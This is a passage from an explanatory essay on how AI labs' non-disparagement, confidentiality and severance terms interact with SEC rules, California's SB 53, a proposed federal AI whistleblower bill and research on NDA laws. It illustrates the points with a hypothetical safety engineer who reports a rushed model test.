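| Monolith Resources, private energy technology | 2023 | Departing staff gave up whistleblower awards | $225,000 |
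| AppFolio, property software | 2024 | Departing staff gave up whistleblower awards | About $690,000 |

Besides its problems with the SEC, Activision faced a California agency's allegation, cited by Arnow-Richman and colleagues, that it pressed employees to sign away their right to speak to the agency's investigators.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke Rule 21F-17. They alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive whistleblower awards. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over its agreements, tell employees about their rights and pay a fine for each improper agreement. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement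 terms from its exit papers.

The 2024 general release that Vox published supports only part of the complaint. Its exception for government agencies makes the first two allegations look weak for people who signed that version, though older agreements may have been stricter. The third allegation is stronger because signers waive money from an agency's action. OpenAI could answer that an SEC award is payment for a tip, not money an agency wins on someone's behalf. An employee without a lawyer would probably not notice the difference.

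No penalty against OpenAI seems to have followed. The SEC usually doesn't announce investigations that it drops, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it thought the agreements were lawful, lacked evidence or never looked closely.

If the SEC had acted against OpenAI, the closest match on wording would have been Monolith, another private company whose departing staff gave up whistleblower awards. D. E. Shaw's pressure on staff was more similar to OpenAI's, because it withheld money they had already earned until they signed a statement, much as OpenAI held back vested equity. D. E. Shaw paid a penalty over 40 times as large as Monolith's. But its statement dealt directly with complaints to regulators, while OpenAI required a broad release, so I would not assume that the SEC would have treated OpenAI as harshly.

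OpenAI's terms look fairly ordinary on this test, because other companies also used the term in its release that is hardest to reconcile with a federal rule, the waiver of whistleblower awards. In September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with seven listed companies, including AppFolio and the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion, over agreements in which staff gave up these awards. Together the companies paid more than $3 million.

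Less evidence is available about the other labs. Google's hiring agreement and Neel Nanda's agreement with Anthropic both allowed signers to report to regulators, but the published wording of each doesn't make clear whether they had to give up any award for doing so.

Rule 21F-17 would help Dana only if the rushed test were connected to a securities violation. If the lab had assured investors that it tested the model for two weeks, she could tell the SEC, because a false statement to investors can be fraud even at a private company. She would have no protection if she told a newspaper the same thing. At a listed company such as Google or Meta, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect staff who report securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

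### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, to address dangers that break no law. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI exceeded the revenue threshold, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research institute. Other labs have probably qualified since by training larger models.

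The law forbids a frontier developer to adopt, enforce or enter into any contract that prevents a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures. Neither a confidentiality clause nor a non-disparagement clause can block these disclosures if the employee makes them to one of the recipients listed in the text reproduced by FindLaw: the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Reporters are not on the list, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

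The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. According to FindLaw, a catastrophic risk is one where a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

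LawAI criticises both the threshold and the list. A risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and a risk of hundreds of deaths at different times might not either, since they might not arise from one incident. A cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the list whatever its scale. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, covers a danger of significant harm to a single person. LawAI also worries that people will stay quiet because nobody can calculate such a risk with confidence. The risk is especially hard to estimate for someone who thinks a test was too short, because the company shortened the test that would have shown how dangerous the model is.

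Dana would also have to be a covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. As a safety engineer she probably would have qualified, but a colleague who trained the model might not have. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow, but LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety are likely to qualify. LawAI also sees an advantage in limiting protection to these people, since they are best placed to judge a risk. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, think much depends on how the state interprets the law.

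The definition also doesn't mention former employees. Dana could argue that the lab entered into her severance agreement because of her job there, and that the ban on such contracts would mean little if it ended on her last day. No court seems to have ruled on this. LawAI adds that the law doesn't cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments weakened the bill in several ways, and its sponsor could not later recall key details of those changes.

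SB 53 gives staff a second way to report concerns, which may be more useful to them than the catastrophe clause. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, so a company that breaks its own framework breaks California law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, then lets employees in any job report the breach to a government agency. LawAI points out that they may also report materially misleading statements about these risks. If the lab's framework promised two weeks of testing and the lab allowed two days, Dana's complaint would now be about a breach of the law.

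Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order temporary relief, and must consider how the company's conduct might frighten other employees. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The heavier burden of proof would help someone in her position only if her concerns amounted to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and SB 53 does not list child safety as a catastrophic risk.

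California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more, so it is a stronger deterrent.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter. LawAI also found a gap here, because a person needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The law also doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify who sent a report.

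Congress may limit SB 53. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would block states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. It isn't clear whether such a bill would affect SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

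### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

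In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office connected the bill to the labs' contracts, arguing that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance agreements and NDAs discourages staff from going to the government.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, so Dana would still be covered after leaving. It would protect reports about breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and any failure to respond appropriately to what the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, calls "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring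 a catastrophe first.

*What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, says the act would let a worker who suffered retaliation get her job back, double back pay and damages. It adds that her employer could not use a contract or an arbitration clause to make her give up those rights. The version published by Congress would also forbid discrimination in "post-employment" terms. That might cover a company that excluded a critic from a tender offer, though nobody has tested the wording.

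AIWI sees two remaining gaps in the bill. The bill has no equivalent of Rule 21F-17, so a company could leave an overbroad clause in its contracts and rely on staff not knowing that it has no force against a protected report. AIWI wants the bill to explicitly ban companies from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports. It also wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

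According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill protects warnings given to Congress, the Justice Department or one's own boss. Dana could use those channels if she had reason to think the short test had left a specific danger unaddressed. A belief that more testing is generally better would probably not be enough.

Grassley's bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and it would then have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is unclear what they will do about AI.

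### How the facts change Dana's position

No rule in force lets Dana tell the reporter that a lawful test was rushed. One additional fact would improve her position, but usually only for a report to the government. The table assumes the lab is a large frontier developer and leaves out the federal bill.

| What else is true | Report to the government | Statement to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No clear protection | Breaches her agreement |
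| She has reasonable cause to see a catastrophic danger | SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general, if it covers former staff | Breaches her agreement |
| The lab broke its own published framework | State law protects the report, with the same doubt about former staff | The Silenced No More Act might protect it |
| The lab misled investors about the test | Rule 21F-17 protects a report to the SEC | Probably breaches her agreement |
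| The lab overworked the testers | She may go to the labour board | *McLaren Macomb* protects remarks about the hours, not the model's safety |
| Her manager harassed her | She may report the harassment | The Silenced No More Act protects remarks about the harassment |

The third row gives Dana her best chance of speaking publicly about safety itself. SB 53 makes a breach of the framework unlawful, and the Silenced No More Act lets workers disclose unlawful acts "in the workplace" to anyone. The lab would argue that this phrase covers how it treats staff, not how it tests a model. The act includes any conduct a worker reasonably believes to be unlawful, which favours Dana, but it mainly concerns harassment and discrimination. She would be taking a considerable risk because the argument is untested and might be decided in private arbitration.

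It is reasonable for the law to favor disclosure to regulators over disclosure to journalists. An official can examine confidential test results without passing them to competitors, and can hear the company's side before anyone is alarmed. Dana also accepted money for her promise. But the argument for favoring regulators is weaker when they can't act on what they learn. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. So even if SB 53 protected Dana's report about a lawful but dangerous test, the official who received it might have no power to make the lab run the test again.

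## Whether AI labs' terms differ from ordinary startup practice

Some people defend the labs' exit terms as ordinary business practice. They argue that non-disparagement and secrecy clauses are standard in severance agreements, and that the labs took theirs from the templates law firms give to startups.

Sam McCandlish used part of this argument when he called Anthropic's terms standard. The startup founder who had compared severance templates made the rest of it, but only in defense of Anthropic. The founder warned that OpenAI's case was different because its staff had much more to lose.

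### Where the clauses are standard

The claim about severance agreements is well supported. Every separation agreement that workers leaked to Business Insider had a non-disparagement clause, and so did the founder's templates.

Broad confidentiality clauses are ordinary too. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites research by Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman on employment contracts from federal trade-secret lawsuits. They found that 97% of the contracts covered everything the employer considered confidential, and 40% made no exception even for public information or an employee's general skills. Almost all of the contracts lasted indefinitely. Contracts that end up in court may be stricter than average, but OpenAI's confidentiality terms would not have been unusual among them.

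Investors also expect startups to use confidentiality agreements. Startups and investors use the National Venture Capital Association's model term sheet as a starting point for their deals. It requires every founder, employee and consultant to sign a non-disclosure agreement in a form the investors find acceptable, as quoted in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026).

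OpenAI's non-disparagement clause was not unusually broad either. Bullock and Arnold (2025) fairly objected that the company's terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising it, even on the basis of publicly known facts. But the law firm's severance template also covers true remarks and has no end date.

The claim fails for OpenAI because its exit agreement was not a severance agreement. OpenAI asked people who had resigned to sign it and paid them nothing extra. The claim also doesn't cover Anthropic's foreign employment contracts.

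A fairer comparison for OpenAI is with other private companies' rules on former employees' equity, some of which are strict. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* points out that the payroll software company Rippling barred former employees who worked for competitors from selling their shares, and said it did so to avoid sharing information with rivals. In at least two of OpenAI's tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. These rules put people who leave at a disadvantage, but former employees can't avoid them by promising to keep quiet.

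### What a template can explain

OpenAI probably adapted its release from a template, but that can't explain the passage on vested units or the equity agreement's rule for cancelling them. It also can't explain why OpenAI kept pressing employees who asked for more time or hired a lawyer, since by then the clause was no longer an oversight.

There is less evidence on Anthropic, because nobody has published its default severance agreement. Neel Nanda's is the only one whose wording is public, and he had a lawyer to negotiate changes to it. His agreement required him to keep even its existence secret, whereas the law firm's template requires secrecy only about the terms and the negotiations. That suggests Anthropic did not simply copy a template like the founder's, though another template may contain the same wording.

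One participant in the 2024 discussion said they would think somewhat better of Anthropic if a lawyer had included the clauses without prompting and no employee had ever objected, but much worse if its leaders had asked for the clauses or had kept them when a departing employee wanted them removed. The one reported refusal to remove them remains unconfirmed.

### The terms on six points

The table compares the terms a departing employee would have faced. "Unknown" means that no public document or first-hand account settles the point.

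| | Standard severance agreement | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to decide | People the company let go with severance | Staff leaving with vested units, including those who resigned | People offered severance, and some staff hired outside the US; numbers unknown |
| What refusing cost | The severance | The vested units, or the chance to sell them | The severance; for new hires, presumably the job |
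| Scope of the non-disparagement clause | Often includes true remarks, sometimes only to certain listeners | Remarks to any third party, if reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation | Any disparaging or untrue remark in Nanda's agreement; otherwise unknown |
| Duration | No end date in the law firm's template | No end date | Unknown |
| Secrecy of the agreement | Usually the terms | The terms, "now and forever" | The terms and existence in Nanda's agreement; McCandlish called some others unclear |
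| Carve-outs | Usually illegal conduct | Government agencies, court orders, sexual harassment and labour rights in the 2024 version; earlier versions unknown | Whistleblowing under British law, police and regulators in Nanda's agreement; US versions unknown |

OpenAI's terms differ most from ordinary practice in the first two rows of the table. Its non-disparagement clause was no harsher than many others, and its 2024 carve-outs look reasonable.

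Anthropic's severance agreements were roughly standard, apart from the secrecy about their existence. Unlike standard severance agreements, OpenAI's asked people to give up equity they had already earned if they wanted to keep their freedom to speak.

### Two people who refuse to sign

In a hypothetical example, Priya and Tom are engineers at different companies. Each earns $25,000 a month and would give up as much as $200,000 to stay free to criticise their employer after leaving.

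Suppose Priya's company lays her off and offers her three months' pay, $75,000, if she promises not to disparage it. She values her freedom to criticize the company more than the money, so she refuses. Tom earns the same salary and values that freedom equally, but he resigns from a company that uses OpenAI's old terms. If he refuses to sign, he loses 4,000 vested units worth $500 each, a total of $2 million or 80 months' pay, so he signs.

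| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Has before the offer | Nothing beyond her final pay | $2 million in vested units |
| Has after signing | $75,000 | $2 million in vested units |
| Has after refusing | Nothing beyond her final pay | Nothing beyond his final pay |

Priya gains money by signing, while Tom only keeps what he already had. If Tom refuses, he loses $2 million he had when he resigned.

Tom might suspect that the company is bluffing. But even if he thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that it would cancel his units, refusing costs him $400,000 on average, more than his freedom is worth to him. He would refuse only if he thought the chance was below 10%. The secrecy clause would also make it harder for him to judge the threat by asking former colleagues.

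How much money is at stake and whether the employee already owns it are separate problems. If Priya were an executive and her company offered her $2 million in severance, she would sign too. She would be under as much pressure as Tom, but the company would be paying for her silence. If Tom had only $20,000 in vested units, he would refuse to sign, but he would still lose money he had earned.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that the company dismissed him in 2024 shortly before his first equity vested. The equity was worth close to $1 million, and OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit papers. He refused. The amount put him under great pressure to sign, but he had not yet earned the equity, so OpenAI was offering him something in return. Zvi accepts that this was a real exchange but suspects that OpenAI timed the dismissal to gain leverage. OpenAI said it dismissed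 him for leaking information.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him for free, later said OpenAI had restored the equity. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity, so "restored" may mean only that it told Kokotajlo he could keep his.

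### Why the same clause may matter more at an AI lab

Even if Anthropic's severance terms were ordinary, they could do more harm at an AI lab than at most startups. Users notice when a route-planning app crashes, whether or not employees are allowed to mention it, but they can't tell from a finished AI product that the lab cut a safety test short.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the companies knew a great deal that the public didn't about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, which left employees "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Even under SB 53, outsiders depend on insiders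 to learn whether a company follows its own safety framework.

Eleven of the letter's signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind signatories, said he had nothing in particular to warn about and had signed partly to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

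The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
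3. It will support open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Until an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff may take their concerns to the public.

A company could meet the signatories' first demand by adding an exception for criticism about risks to the non-disparagement clause in an ordinary severance agreement. Anthropic later did something close to this when it promised not to enforce its clause against safety concerns.

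The argument that outsiders need information is also stronger against confidentiality clauses than against non-disparagement clauses. Without her non-disparagement clause, Dana could give her opinion of the lab and criticise it using public facts, but her confidentiality clause would still bar her from revealing an unpublished test schedule.

Opinions can be informative. Kokotajlo revealed no secrets when he explained why he resigned, but outsiders learned that someone who had seen the company's work from the inside did not trust the company.

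### Replies to the letter

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that the spirit of the letter was sensible but that disclosing confidential information from AI labs could be "outright dangerous". He thought the letter would allow safety staff to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He would have supported a narrower policy that protected discussions of risk that left out confidential material.

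William Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes between two kinds of confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. One is trade secrets, such as the details a competitor would need to copy a system. The other includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. For example, someone could reveal, without helping a rival, that a lab spent two days on a test instead of two weeks. But a report that a model is good at breaking into a particular kind of computer system might contain no trade secrets and still be useful to criminals.

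Zvi considered the first three demands uncontroversial but thought the demand about confidential disclosures went too far. He distinguished between being fired, losing equity and being sued, and thought it reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue people for raising the alarm. This seems a good compromise. A company can hardly be expected to keep someone on a project after they have published its confidential documents, but it doesn't need to ruin a former employee financially as well.

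Achiam's objection is strongest against the rule that employees may go public while no adequate channel exists, because employees would decide for themselves whether the company's channel was adequate. The signatories included the rule because companies had little incentive to build a good channel unless they faced consequences for not having one.

The companies could also reply that employees already had ways to raise concerns. OpenAI had created an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic said her company had one for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, thought something was missing. If a team got too little time to follow OpenAI's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities, he said, it could complain only to OpenAI.

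Aschenbrenner says he sent the board a memo about weak protection against espionage, and that HR gave him a formal warning for it. He says the company later told him the memo was why it had dismissed him instead of warning him again. If his account is true, it shows how an internal complaint can go wrong. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel, but not the independent outside recipient that the signatories wanted.

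Defamation law already covers false accusations, so the better defence of non-disparagement clauses is the startup founder's point that a company often can't answer a former employee without revealing confidential facts. A lab accused of rushing a test might have to publish details of the test to defend itself. But it could show those details to a regulator or outside evaluator instead, and it could still deny the accusation.

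Achiam also worried about trust among staff. He said lab leaders had long let employees warn publicly about AI as long as they didn't share confidential information, and he predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might disclose what they heard. Askell replied that colleagues had asked for her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing she might cause a delay, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that Achiam's fear needn't come true, though she was talking about raising objections inside the company, not about publishing secrets afterwards. Neither gave a reason to stop former employees from using public information to criticise a lab.

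Platformer found the warnings short on detail. The only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The letter alone can't show whether the signatories had little to reveal or their agreements prevented them from revealing more, but researchers have studied what other workers disclosed after the law loosened their agreements.

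### Glassdoor reviews after three states narrowed NDAs

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studies the effect of laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. It uses reviews from Glassdoor, where current and former employees rate companies from one to five stars. The paper's term "NDA" includes non-disparagement clauses, because companies often combine the two.

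After the laws took effect, average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where one of the three researchers works. The sections of reviews on a company's drawbacks became about 8% longer, while the sections on its advantages stayed the same length.

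A simple comparison of ratings before and after the laws would be misleading, because the same states passed other measures against harassment around that time. The working paper *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022) therefore compares three things at once, using reviews from January 2015 to June 2021 and the Payscale survey of who had an NDA in each industry.

A method called a triple difference can estimate the effect of California's NDA law on ratings. In an invented example, ratings fall after the law by 0.20 stars in finance, where NDAs are common, and by 0.05 stars in construction, where they are rarer. Other California laws that affect both industries equally can't explain the 0.15-star difference, but a national change in finance might. So the researchers also look at a state with no such law, such as Texas. If ratings there fall by 0.03 stars in finance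 and 0.01 in construction, the difference is 0.02 stars. Subtracting this from 0.15 leaves 0.13 stars as the estimated effect of the law. The method works the same way with millions of reviews.

In the working paper's estimate, ratings would have fallen by 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had an NDA, compared with one where nobody did. About 60% of workers in an average industry had one, so the effect there was about 0.16 stars (0.27 × 0.6), or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. The published estimate is a little larger, at 6%.

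The estimated 22% increase in mentions of harassment is also smaller in absolute terms than it sounds. In the working paper, about 1.9% of reviews used words such as "bully" or "threaten" in the section on drawbacks, so the increase was from about 19 to 23 in every 1,000 reviews.

The researchers believe that workers were reporting more, not that workplaces had suddenly become worse. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which supports this explanation because it suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. The researchers attribute 20% to 30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, so a law that got no publicity might have had less effect.

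The working paper also gives examples of how NDAs worked before the laws. An article for human resources managers advised companies to have all new staff sign one, so that a strongly worded letter could later persuade them to remove a bad review. Pariss Athena, who had described racism at a large tech company on a podcast, asked the host to take the episode down because she had signed an NDA as an intern and forgotten about it.

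### Why the result carries over only partly

The study supports the letter's general idea that agreements like these keep negative information from people who could use it. However, several differences make the study harder to apply to safety tests at AI labs.

The three laws covered unlawful conduct and left trade secrets protected. A rushed safety test is often lawful, and its details are usually confidential, so a similar law would leave AI lab employees as restricted as before in raising most technical concerns. Holstead and colleagues found evidence of the same limit in press coverage. Once the laws were in place, companies based in those states received more news coverage, with a more negative tone and more articles that cited employees as sources. The increase came from subjects such as legal disputes and crime, while financial coverage did not change. Employees seem to have spoken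 more freely only about the subjects the laws covered.

Readers can also make better use of an employer review than of a technical warning. Many people can recognise a bullying manager, and job seekers can compare hundreds of reviews. But only a few people may know that a lab shortened a particular test, and an outsider would struggle to judge whether the shorter test was good enough.

Lab employees can also be easier to identify than reviewers at a company with 50,000 employees. If one of six testers spoke to a reporter, the lab might work out who it was within an hour. Lifting a restriction could therefore help less at a lab, because people would still fear informal retaliation. Restrictions could also silence lab employees more effectively than they silence Glassdoor reviewers, in which case the study understates the problem.

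The study's argument about competition applies better to AI labs. The researchers found some evidence that after the laws, ratings varied more between companies in the same labour market, which made good employers easier to tell apart from bad ones. If every lab's former staff must stay silent, a careful lab can't easily show that it is more careful than its rivals. Companies rarely solve this on their own, because if only one drops its NDAs, job seekers hear complaints only about that company. In the draft study by deHaan and colleagues, companies in states that restricted NDAs kept more of their staff and became more profitable, which suggests that companies can benefit when the law makes all of them change at once.

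The research closest to safety reporting is *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, which found that workplaces in states that narrowed NDAs had significantly more federal safety inspections started by whistleblowers. Those inspectors could act on the reports they received, but officials might not be able to act on a report of an AI test that was inadequate but lawful.

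Restricting NDAs can also have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues studied more than 50,000 venture-backed startups in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They found that after states weakened NDAs in harassment cases, startups there hired about 8% fewer women a year than startups elsewhere. The fall was largest among junior women and at small or mostly male companies. The researchers think these companies hired fewer women to reduce the risk of a public complaint. Startups in those states also became less likely to raise new funding.

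An AI lab might respond similarly, by hiring fewer outspoken safety researchers or keeping them out of important meetings, as Achiam feared. But the same startups also promoted more women to management, and more of their male managers left, often for lower-paid jobs. Some companies therefore seem to have acted on the likely sources of complaints, as well as avoiding people who might complain. A lab worried about what its testers might say could likewise give them the two weeks they asked for.
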